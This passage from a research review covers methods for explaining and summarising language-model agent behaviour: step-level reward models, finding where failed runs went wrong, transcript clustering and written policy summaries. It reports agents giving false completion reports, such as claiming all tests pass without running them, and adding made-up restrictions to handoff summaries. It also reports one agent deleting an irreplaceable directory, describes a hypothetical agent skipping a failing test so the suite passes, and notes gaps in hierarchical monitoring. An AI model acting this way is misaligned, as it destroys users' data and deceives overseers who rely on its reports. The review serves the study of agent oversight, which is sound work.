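A process-reward model scores individual steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter process-reward model, on runs in which people had labelled each step correct or incorrect. Most steps are correct, so a model could do fairly well by approving everything. To prevent this, they rewarded Scout on failed runs mainly for the share of correct steps it approved multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it caught.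 This product is zero if Scout approves every step.

They report that Scout finds the first mistake more accurately than much larger general models, even on scientific tasks that it never saw in training. Using Scout to choose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. But Scout learned to reproduce people's opinions about mistakes, and a step that people consider a mistake does not necessarily lower the agent's chance of success.

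In a small enough environment, researchers can infer something like a reinforcement-learning agent's action values from a language model's behaviour. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that moves through a 9 × 9 grid to fetch a key and open a door. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that best explain an agent's choices. The environment had four possible actions and 142 possible states, but the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in states held out from fitting, compared with 25% for guessing. The method therefore seems unlikely to work well for an agent working in a code base, which has far more possible states and actions.

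Token entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are when it draws each token. Computing it requires access to those probabilities, but no reruns or second model. Huang and colleagues looked for low entropy, but researchers who train language-model agents tend to look for high entropy, because an agent with more than one likely choice may reach different outcomes depending on which it takes.

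*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes one such method, which picks up to four steps in each run to replay with a different action. It multiplies the entropy of the tool call by a bonus that depends on the type of action. File edits get the largest bonus, and actions that only read get none. However, among the decisive steps that Shen and colleagues found, 81% were reads and only 6% were edits. Reads made up 75% of all steps, so they were not especially likely to be decisive, but a method that favours edits would tend to pick steps after the agent has already formed the wrong idea.

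The entropy also depends on where in a step it is measured. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports that in 500 coding runs, entropy was high while the model reasoned and fell sharply when it began to write the tool call. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. So the final command could have low entropy even at a step where the agent had wavered for a long time. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) sets out a fair test of such scores, which measures the effect of intervening at every step, not only at those the score picks out.

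### Asking a language model where the run went wrong

The easiest method is to give the transcript to a language model and ask which steps were decisive. Dubois and colleagues suggest asking it for the "critical juncture", where the agent departed from a standard solution. The answer arrives in seconds and comes with an explanation, which can make people too quick to trust it.

In early tests, automatic methods were poor at finding the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues compiled Who&When, a collection of 184 failures of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best automatic method identified the right step 14.2% of the time. In the same month, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) published *TRAIL*, which contains 148 transcripts with 841 labelled errors. The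 best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on joint accuracy, which requires both the location and the type of an error to be right.

Scores have risen since then. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When for five existing methods running on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) investigates a transcript over several sessions. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it beat the best competing method by 19 percentage points in joint accuracy on the larger part of TRAIL, but it cost two to three times as much.

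Newer benchmarks use longer runs, and scores on them are even lower. Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 failures that average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. The five methods found between 2.8% and 13.2% of the root causes. Their own method, which picks out suspicious steps and then checks whether the error came from an earlier instruction, found 24.1%. On Traverse, which Rahman and colleagues built from their labelled runs, the best of six large models found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed SWE-bench runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. On scientific tasks, where runs average only ten steps, the best score was 63.2%.

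An exact match may be too strict a test. In the SWE-bench part of Traverse, GPT-5.5 named the labelled step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps of it 48.7% of the time. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests one reason for such gaps. Some models name the output that revealed an error, while the label marks the decision that caused it. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time, which makes a score of 24.1% look less poor. Some benchmarks, however, are easy to game by guessing a position, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares judges with simple rules. On TRAIL, always choosing the middle step was right for 10% of the information-retrieval transcripts, while GPT-4o, an older model that was given only basic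 facts about each step, was never exactly right.

All these scores measure agreement with human opinion. *ReCast* (2026) describes a benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose labels have a firmer basis. Its makers took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only those that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure. But the errors are artificial, and the runs average fewer than eight steps.

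Shen and colleagues instead checked judges against reruns of natural failures. They asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to identify the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. The judges named 95 different steps. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of these steps, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. With as few as 16 reruns on each side of a step, the comparison could easily miss a small drop but would usually reveal a large one.

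Abandoning each failing run where the reruns recommended it and starting again would raise the agent's expected success on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the steps the judges named would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the two newest judges also found a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs, and restarting those runs discards a success. Shen and colleagues tested their own restart points with 240 new runs, of which 39% succeeded, compared with 26% when the agent carried on.

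These results are strong evidence against using a judge to decide when to restart an agent, but I would not conclude that the judges were wrong about the mistakes.

The step a judge picks may be a habitual mistake, like the symptom patch above, where the agent did no worse than usual but a better action would have made the run succeed. Rerunning the agent alone cannot show whether this is so. *ToolAnchor* (2026) uses a stronger model to choose a turning point and propose a better action there, then reruns the agent from that action to see whether it helps. This can expose a habitual mistake if the stronger model knows a better action.

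### Runs that have no single decisive step

Many failures build up gradually. Shen and colleagues classed 30 of their 47 failures as erosion, meaning that no single step accounted for half of the total loss. In repeated simulations on the measured curves, their procedure identified the largest drop only 28% of the time. Rahman and colleagues found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Small losses also take many reruns to measure. If a run's success rate falls by 0.60 over twelve steps, 0.05 at each, it takes about 800 reruns on each side of a step for the drop to be twice its standard error. For such a run, a graph of the success rate would be more useful to the engineer than any single step.

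Agents also repair some of their mistakes. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9% of successful research runs. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, compared with 19% for agents doing general computer tasks. They attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test reveals errors that a software agent would otherwise miss. A summary that shows the mistake but not the repair would make the software agents look much worse than they are.

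Some steps cannot be rerun. An agent can't unsend an email to a customer, and a live website may have changed by the next day. Even in isolated containers, Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 selected runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. *SPROUT* (2026) warns against restoring the conversation alone, since the agent would remember edits that the files do not contain. Saving the files as well is fairly quick. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026) took about four seconds to create and ten to restore, but they did not capture running programs or open tool sessions.

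The most worrying steps may be those that do harm without affecting the result. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, and the run still counted as solved. The agent's chance of success probably rose when it freed the space, so a method that looks for drops in that chance would treat the worst step in the transcript as a good one. In their audit, they found 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible, and a search for text patterns missed 77% of them.

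One remedy is to estimate the chance of harm separately from the chance of success, much as *Agents' Last Doubt* recorded critical errors separately. Rare harm would still be easy to miss. If an agent does something destructive in 1% of continuations, 20 reruns will include no instance of it about 82% of the time.

### Which steps to show

Showing people the important states still makes sense for language-model agents, but they need to see a stretch of steps, and whoever chooses it has to name the outcome those steps are important for. When an agent fails a task it sometimes solves, the best-supported choice is the stretch from the largest drop to the point of no return. This stretch is usually short enough to read. Shen and colleagues established a point of no return in all 47 runs, although they often could not identify the decisive step. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading about five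 turns before and after a moment of interest, which resembles the context that HIGHLIGHTS includes around each important state.

Few developers can run hundreds of reruns for every failure. A language-model judge can suggest where to start reading, and reruns can then check the few cases in which the exact cause matters. This is a reasonable way to debug an agent but a poor way to describe its policy, because it selects failures and omits the dangers that the agent handled well. HIGHLIGHTS could identify such moments from action values alone, but finding them in transcripts requires trying the alternatives.

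The experiments with transcripts have measured success rates and agreement with labels. They have not tested whether reading the selected steps makes people better at predicting what a language-model agent will do, or at choosing between two agents.

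## Diversity, frequency and clustering

The states with the highest importance scores are often similar. In Pac-Man, the difference in value between the best and worst actions may be largest when two ghosts close in beside a power pellet, so five clips chosen by importance alone could all show that scene. The viewer would learn how the agent handles one danger and almost nothing else. The 50-move gap in HIGHLIGHTS keeps clips from overlapping, but the same scene can recur later in that game or in any of the other 49.

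### Keeping near-duplicates out of a summary

Amir and Amir designed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to deal with this. The original algorithm compares a new state s with the least important state in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares s with the most similar state in the summary, s′, and replaces s′ with s if I(s) > I(s′). Finding the most similar state requires a distance measure. Amir and Amir suggest the Euclidean distance between feature vectors, and their Pac-Man agents already represented each state with seven features.

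Suppose the summary holds three ghost chases with importance scores of 50, 48 and 45, a power pellet scoring 20 and a quiet corridor scoring 5. If a fourth chase scores 47, HIGHLIGHTS drops the corridor to make room for it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares the new chase with the most similar chase in the summary, perhaps the one scoring 45, so the corridor stays.

The rule preserves variety already in the summary but doesn't search for more. If the first five clips are all chases that score above 40, a power-pellet clip that scores 20 is compared with the most similar chase and rejected because its score is lower. Two nearly identical clips can also remain in the summary because the algorithm never compares accepted clips with each other.

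Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, do compare them. When a new clip arrives at a full summary, there are k + 1 candidates, and their program keeps the k that maximise

max d(sᵢ, sⱼ) × min d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where d is a distance between 0 and 1 and both terms range over all pairs of clips. If four candidates lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 on a line and there is room for three, the best set is 0, 0.2 and 1, with a score of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Keeping 0.1 instead of 0.2 would halve the score, because two of the clips would be closer together.

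Huang and colleagues collect an agent's 1,000 most critical states and describe each one by the output of the network's last hidden layer, the numbers that the network computes just before it produces an action. They then group the states into ten clusters with k-means++ and show the most critical state from each cluster. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance from points to their cluster centres. After placing a chosen number of centres among the points, it assigns every point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points, then repeats these two steps until little changes. K-means++ is a version that spreads out the starting centres.

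Hidden-layer features group states that the network processes in a similar way, which may not be how a person would group them. If a car has never learned to tell an occupied crosswalk from an empty one, both might fall in the same cluster, and the viewer would then see only one of them. K-means also returns ten clusters regardless of how many kinds of danger the agent faces.

There is little evidence on how much the clustering itself contributes. Huang and colleagues compared their critical states with random states and with a one-minute recording, so their study can't separate the effect of clustering from the effect of choosing critical states. Amir and Amir did compare HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with plain HIGHLIGHTS, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people more with the hardest choice between agents.

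### Common moments and rare ones

Importance and variety are not the only reasons to show a moment. Sequeira and Gervasio select moments in four ways:

| Criterion | Moments it selects |
|---|---|
| Frequency | States that the agent visited most often or least often |
| Certainty | States where the agent almost always took the same action, or spread its choices evenly |
| Value | States worth at least as much as every state observed to follow them (maxima), or no more than any of them (minima) |
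| Sequence | A likely path from a minimum to a valuable maximum |

The first two require only counts of what the agent did, so someone with transcripts but no action values could use them after grouping the steps into recurring states.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested summaries of three agents that played Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then a river. One agent was well tuned. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of time. The third had received such a heavy penalty for drowning that it never crossed the river. The analysis covered 77 people. Each saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with the three agents always shown side by side, and rated how far each agent could get in the game and how much help it needed.

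The table shows how much people's relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' actual relative performance. Zero is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible difference.

| Summary | Clips | Level reached | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 4 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 4 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Minima | 4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
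| Half minima, half maxima | 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each type | 6 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence, minimum to maximum | 1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw frequent states accurately judged how far the agents could get but were very poor at judging how much help the agents needed. The reverse was true for people who saw infrequent states. People who saw a mixture judged both well.

The summary with one clip of each type had the most clips and the most variety, but it did badly, and people were less confident in their answers with it than with any other summary. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused people. They also point out that half of the clips showed the agent in infrequent situations or unsure what to do, which led people to underestimate the agent. A single sequence of at most 80 moves did much better. Balance was not always necessary, though, since clips of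 only the states where the agent was most certain scored 0.09 and 0.02. No summary conveyed that the agent that feared water had trouble mainly with the river, and people thought it needed practice everywhere.

A summary that shows one clip of each type gives rare situations as much space as common ones. Amir and Amir warned that people may give too much or too little weight to particular events, and recommended that a summary convey how likely its states are.

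### From transcripts to clusters

Many current tools for sorting transcripts follow the stages of Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2024 to study how people use the company's chatbot, Claude:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of some aspect of it, such as what the user wanted.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
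3. K-means groups the embeddings into clusters.
4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a name and description for it.
5. A language model groups the clusters under broader headings, which gives a hierarchy that a person can browse.

A developer could apply this to coding agents by asking, in the first stage, what the agent did after a test failed. The clusters would then mostly reflect reactions to failed tests, but any mistakes in the summaries would carry over into them.

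The first stage is also the most expensive. In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) argues that having a language model read every run costs too much at production volumes, and that reading only a sample leaves gaps. His system, also called Taxi, clusters single steps instead of whole runs. It embeds each step once, runs k-means on the embeddings, and uses a language model only to name each cluster from a small sample. It can also sort steps by text pattern, since tool names and error messages tend to recur word for word. A step that matches no pattern stays unsorted, whereas k-means assigns every step to a cluster, even if it fits poorly. A third, experimental method uses a cheaper kind of model to choose among written definitions, but Dar has not yet tested it across the full system.

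A coding agent can refine the clusters by reading steps from the middle and the edge of each one. It splits a cluster if the steps at the edge look like a different activity, and merges clusters that share a theme.

Dar gives five examples of faults that users found this way. In one, a search tool silently failed on valid search patterns and returned no matches. The agent tried something else and often still finished its task, so no single run looked broken. In another, agents looked up the same unchanging fact about their infrastructure thousands of times. Users noticed both faults because near-identical steps collected in one cluster. A method that discards near-duplicates would have removed this evidence unless it also kept a count. However, the examples are anecdotes, and Dar does not estimate how many faults the clusters missed.

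### Runs as paths through a state machine

Once every step has a label, a run becomes a sequence of labels, and the labels can serve as the recurring states that a code terminal doesn't provide. The chance of moving from behaviour i to behaviour j is then easy to estimate:

P(j | i) = number of times j follows i / number of times any step follows i

Dar did this for four models from 2025 that judged 2,737 security warnings about code, in 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps. Gemini 3 Pro tended to alternate between locating code and reading code other than the lines in question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 often consulted a tool that lists vulnerability patterns just before giving a verdict, which the two Gemini models rarely did.

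With 29 behaviours, the uncertainty about the next step was about 4.2 bits, as much as if 18 behaviours were equally likely. Knowing the current behaviour reduced it to 3.3 bits, or about 10 equally likely behaviours. Also knowing the behaviour before that reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. A diagram of single transitions therefore loses little by leaving out the previous behaviour, but it still predicts the agent's next behaviour poorly.

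### Similar in topic or similar in conduct

Researchers chose the seven features of the Pac-Man agents to include only things that matter to play. A general-purpose model embeds a transcript step without any such selection. If a step contains one sentence about the agent's plan and 200 lines of code, the code may largely determine which other steps count as similar.

Dar sorted the same steps in two ways, each time dividing them first by tool. Text patterns gave 29 categories of conduct, such as tracing where data flows or recovering from an error. Embeddings gave clusters about the subject of the code, such as database queries, redirects or web forms. Choosing steps from different embedding clusters would therefore show the variety in the agent's assignments rather than in its conduct. The subjects were still informative, since all four models judged front-end warnings correctly only about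 a quarter of the time but were almost always right about third-party or non-production code.

Even the categories of behaviour in a run partly reflect the task. Dar counted how often each behaviour occurred in a run and compared runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two runs have the same mix of behaviours. Two different models working on the same warning scored 0.58 on average. One model working on two different warnings scored 0.29, barely more than the 0.23 for unrelated runs. Badertdinov and Golubev did recognise agents by their habits, but they averaged over many runs, and a habit can show clearly in an average while hardly affecting the similarity of any two runs. Reading ten transcripts is more like comparing individual runs, as Dar did, than averaging over many.

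Runs can also involve similar behaviour but reach different conclusions. On one warning, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and made the same query, but one reported a vulnerability and the other a false alarm. Across all the warnings, pairs of models that disagreed were only 0.022 less similar in behaviour than pairs that agreed. Clustering runs by behaviour would therefore group many right and wrong answers together, because the errors were in the models' judgement rather than their investigation.

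Some methods make clusters better reflect how agents behave. When Dar built categories of small mistakes, he hid file names, paths and programming languages, and gave instructions never to sort by repository or type of vulnerability. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each log entry in plain language, then breaks the sentences into parts such as who did what to what, and under which conditions. Ma and colleagues don't use text similarity. They describe each combination of model and scaffold by 16 measures, including which actions it takes, when it takes them and how its errors spread, and cluster the combinations into five types. In all these methods, someone decides in advance which differences count, as someone did in choosing the seven features for Pac-Man.

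### Categories fixed in advance

Clusters induced from the data can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to list. But they change with the data, which makes it hard to compare this month's agent with last month's. Taxi can sort new steps into old categories, although Dar warns that these categories may fit badly as agents drift.

The alternative is a standard list. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used 150 transcripts to develop MAST, which lists 14 ways that systems of several agents working together fail, under three headings. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, present ACT·ONOMY, which covers behaviour in general and has 10 actions (such as planning, retrieval and reflecting), 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. They built it from 565 descriptions of agents in 20 research papers, and acknowledge that such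 descriptions may emphasise what agents are designed to do and omit behaviour that only shows up in transcripts.

A list is useful only if different readers apply it in the same way. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For MAST, the expert annotators reached a κ of 0.88. Gao and colleagues tested each level of ACT·ONOMY separately on passages from transcripts (the last column uses an extension of κ to three raters):

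| Level | Two people, 90 passages | A person and a model, 36 passages | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
| 120 finer categories | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

People agree with one another well on the broad actions but poorly on the finest categories. At the finest level, the models agree with one another much more than they agree with people, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is right. The figure for agreement between models also covers only passages that all three models picked out. Agreement also varied with the type of text. Two people reached a κ of 0.72 for sub-actions on 20 sentences from research papers, compared with 0.44 on real transcripts.

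Broad categories also work well elsewhere. Ma and colleagues sorted actions into six kinds by matching commands, and the resulting labels agreed with human labels on 500 turns with a κ above 0.85. Dar reports no comparable figure for Taxi's clusters.

Unfortunately, developers often need the fine categories to find the faults they are looking for. In one failed run, Gao and colleagues found an agent that wrote that it should test its change, noted that it couldn't run the server, and submitted anyway. They then searched 32 runs for this pattern and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

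The broad profiles are more stable. Gao and colleagues drew separate samples of 25 runs and found that two profiles of the same agent differed much less than profiles of different agents. But one of the three agents solved mathematics problems while the other two repaired software. Given Dar's finding about assignments, the tasks probably account for part of the difference between agents.

### Finding rare behaviour

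If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n randomly chosen runs include no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that in 0.5% of runs, a coding agent deletes a test to make its code pass. A random sample of 50 transcripts would include no deletions with probability 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78. Five clips, each from a different randomly chosen run, would show none with probability 0.975, even if every clip from a run with a deletion captured it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires 598 transcripts.

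HIGHLIGHTS can do better than choosing clips at random if the agent's action values are high for the right move and low for the harmful one. Clustering might serve the same purpose for a reader who has only transcripts. In a collection of ten thousand runs, about 50 would contain a deleted test. If those runs form their own cluster, picking one run from each cluster is certain to include one of them.

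K-means has little reason to give them one. Dividing a cluster into groups of n₁ and n₂ runs, whose means are a distance δ apart, lowers the total squared distance by

n₁n₂δ² / (n₁ + n₂)

If the 50 runs sit in a cluster of 2,000, with their mean a distance d from the mean of the other 1,950, giving them their own centre lowers the total squared distance by about 49d². Using that centre instead to split another cluster of 2,000 into equal halves, whose means are δ apart, lowers it by 500δ². The rare runs therefore get the centre only if d is more than about 3.2 times δ. They are unlikely to be that far away when whole runs are embedded, because a deleted test may be one step in a run of ordinary debugging. Clustering single steps, as Taxi does, should help here, because the deletion then makes up most of the text being compared.

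| How the examples are chosen | Chance of including a case |
|---|---|
| 5 random runs | 2.5% |
| 50 random runs | 22% |
| 598 random runs | 95% |
| One run per cluster, if the behaviour has its own cluster | 100% |
| One random run per cluster, if the behaviour is in a cluster of 2,000 | 2.5% |

Choosing the run nearest the centre of the large cluster would probably be worse than choosing one at random, since the most typical run is unlikely to contain an unusual act. This is a good reason to also read examples from the edge of a cluster.

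Some methods also remove small categories on purpose. Clio leaves out clusters with too few users to protect privacy. An experimental part of Taxi drops any category below a minimum share of the steps, and Gao and colleagues merged or removed rare categories when they finished their list. Ma and colleagues summarise each combination of model and scaffold by medians over hundreds of runs, so something that happens in one run in 200 will hardly change the summary.

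Another option is to look for outliers directly, which is similar to showing the states that an agent visits least. Dar ranked runs by how improbable they were under each agent's own transitions. In the most improbable runs, the agents went to unusual places, such as test files and templates, but most of these runs ended in a correct verdict. Rarity can therefore help a reader choose which runs to inspect, but most of those runs may be harmless.

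Comparing clusters will not reveal a fault that occurs in every run. David and colleagues check separately for defects that all runs share. They also sample tasks that failed every time, which would be left out if they focused on the most variable tasks.

### How much variety to show

Amir and Amir argued for diversity because a summary can show only a few scenes, and a repeated scene wastes one of them. The same is true of transcripts, where a reader learns little from a fortieth example of an expired password. But when someone is looking for faults in an agent, how often a fault recurs is also a finding, and a set of varied examples does not show it.

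Suppose a developer has time to read 20 examples, and four kinds of behaviour make up 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of runs. Dividing the examples in proportion gives 12, 6, 2 and 0, so the developer never sees the rarest behaviour. With five examples of each kind, a quarter of the examples show behaviour that occurs in only one run in 200. The Frogger study suggests that readers of the equal selection would misjudge the agent, probably underrating it if the rare behaviour is a failure.

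The obvious remedy is to print each behaviour's share beside its examples, and Taxi's interface already displays the size and share of each cluster. Sequeira and Gervasio also suggest adding figures on overall performance and a short note on what each clip is meant to show, but they did not test either addition. Neither Dar nor Gao and colleagues tested whether people who read a varied selection of transcripts, with or without the shares, judge an agent more accurately than people who read a random selection.

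## Written summaries in place of selected clips

A clip shows what an agent did on one occasion, and the viewer has to work out whether it usually does the same. Five clips from a grid world might each show the agent turning towards the nearest key, and a viewer might not notice. A written summary can describe this pattern directly, and the description can be based on far more episodes than anyone would watch.

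Text-summarization researchers would call selecting clips extractive, because it copies parts of the original, and writing a summary abstractive. An unrepresentative clip can mislead, but it shows something the agent did, whereas a written summary may describe something that never happened. A written summary can also include facts that a clip can't show, such as how often an agent reviews its own changes, or that it never runs the tests.

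### How SySLLM writes a summary

Earlier methods for describing a whole policy relied on fixed structures. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, for example, grouped an agent's states and presented the policy as a graph of the groups. With SySLLM, Admoni and colleagues instead have a language model write the description in ordinary prose. They tested it mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only part of the grid and has to do things like find a key and unlock a door. The procedure is as follows:

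1. Run the agent for 50 episodes.
2. Turn every observation and action into a short phrase, such as "move forward", using hand-written rules called a captioner. Store the phrases with the reward so far.
3. Give a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) all the captions, a description of the environment and instructions to write a concise summary.
4. Generate ten summaries, T₁ to T₁₀, and convert each into an embedding φ(Tᵢ). Compute the centre of the embeddings and the distance of each summary from it:

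   c = (1/10) Σᵢ φ(Tᵢ),  dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

5. Keep the summary with the fifth-smallest distance.

Admoni and colleagues choose a summary at a middle distance from the centre because summaries near the centre tend to be general, while those further out include details specific to particular situations. This method does not check accuracy. If all ten summaries share a false claim, the chosen one will contain it. A true detail that appears in only one of the ten will probably be lost.

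The captioner also limits what the summary can contain. If its rules leave out door colour, the language model cannot detect that the agent prefers red doors. Transcripts of language-model agents are already text, so they don't need a captioner, though the scaffold still determines what the log records.

The later conference version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), keeps this design and samples the ten summaries with more randomness. It also describes a general procedure for logs too long for the model to read at once, which is to split the log into parts, summarise each, then summarise the summaries, and repeat if necessary. Admoni and colleagues needed this for Crafter, a game modelled on Minecraft, because even five episodes were too much text.

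### What the experts thought of it

Six graduate students who train reinforcement-learning agents watched a two-minute video of each agent they were assigned, then wrote a summary of it using much the same instructions as the language model. Admoni and colleagues split every summary into single points and computed recall and precision, counting partial matches as half. Recall is the share of an expert's points that also appear in SySLLM's text. Precision is the share of SySLLM's points that an expert either made independently or accepted after reading them.

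For the six MiniGrid agents, mean recall was 0.814 and mean precision was 0.819. Adding the two Crafter agents raises these to 0.840 and 0.839. The experts did not always notice the same things. For one agent, SySLLM covered 92% of one expert's points but only 50% of another's.

Admoni and colleagues conclude that the summaries contained little hallucination (invented content). That seems a little generous, since the summaries missed about a sixth of the possible credit for precision, although an expert who had seen two minutes of video could hardly confirm every claim about 50 episodes. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The log records where the agent moved and what was in view, but no checking, so the language model must have added that part.

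The 2026 version also pairs some of the claims with performance figures. For a world with a strip of lava, it supports the claim "Jumps gap consistently" with a success rate of 100%. But MiniGrid agents cross the lava by walking through an opening, and they can't jump. The example shows that a success rate is weak support for a claim about how an agent succeeds.

### Preferred, but no better for recognising an agent

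The user study compared SySLLM's text with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It used three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see well ahead, another saw only a 3 × 3 area, and the third moved at random. After exclusions, 192 participants remained.

Each participant first watched two minutes of an agent's full episodes, then saw both kinds of summary of the same agent. 75.5% of participants preferred the text. In a second task, participants saw only one kind of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing, but they did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. However, people who read the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent.

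The second task probably favoured the clips, because people who saw clips could match video with video, while the others had to translate words into movements. A tie is therefore a respectable result for the text. But the people who preferred the text had just watched the agent at length. They liked it as an account of something they had already seen, so their preference is weak evidence about people who have to rely on the summary alone.

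One participant praised the written summary because the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random and "the summary explains why". SySLLM works from captions of what the agent saw and did, without access to the agent's reasons, so any explanation is the language model's guess. The guess may be right, but this participant seems to have accepted it as a fact about the agent.

### What coding agents leave out of their own reports

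Language-model agents usually write summaries of their own work. When a coding agent finishes, its last message tells the developer what it changed and whether the tests passed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs of tool calls in 5,851 sessions with real developers. They measured omission as

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim in the report refers to / all actions in the log)

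The mean was 0.906, so the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission occurs because the reports were short relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, such a report could cover at most 6.8% of the session's actions. Reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's code, so an incomplete report does not indicate that something went wrong.

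Invented claims are a more serious problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. One report contained the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had searched the test files without running them. Another contained an announcement of a new pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the agent had only looked at existing records. They checked only claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the share of unsupported claims in ordinary reports is probably lower.

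When an agent departed from its plan, the sequence of actions in its report also tended to resemble the plan more than the log. A developer who checks the report against the plan may therefore miss the departure. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long runs, similarly points out that the finished product does not show the directions an agent abandoned, so people have to search the log for them.

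Some summaries are written for the agent itself. When a run becomes too long for the model's context window, the agent writes a handoff summary and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines what these summaries say the agent may do next. Two AI readers confirmed that 1.2–2.4% of summaries contained a restriction with no basis in the run, and that 0.1–1.3% contained a permission with no basis. They read only summaries that a rule had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. If a user rejects one request and the summary turns this into a standing rule, the agent may follow that rule for the rest of the run.

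### Summaries of summaries

A developer with ten thousand transcripts needs a description of the collection, and no model can read it all at once. Anthropic faced this problem when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Clicking a button on a website might be part of a software test or a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single interaction may not show which. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's solution. A model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the original can run to hundreds of thousands. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern.

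Anthropic staff compared a sample of first-level summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. A summary complete enough for that purpose may still leave out what a developer needs to fix an agent.

Second-level summaries are harder to check because they contain broader inferences. If a reviewer agreed that a report suggested a violation, she read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This procedure can catch a false accusation, but it is much less likely to catch harmful use that the report left out, because the reviewer reads the original interactions only when the report already suggests a violation. Sumers and colleagues call the reports "highly reliable" but give no figures.

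An invented example shows how a fact can vanish. Suppose a coding agent disables a failing test at step 41 of a run:

| Level | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Step 41 of one run | The agent marks a failing refund test as "skip", and the test suite then passes. |
| Summary of that run | "The agent corrected the refund calculation and adjusted a test, after which the suite passed." |
| Summary of 200 runs | "The agent usually finds the faulty function, edits it and confirms the fix by running the tests." |

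Each sentence has some support in the level below it. "Adjusted a test" is vague but true, and the last sentence may well describe most of the 200 runs. But someone who reads only that last sentence would conclude that passing tests are good evidence of a fix by the agent.

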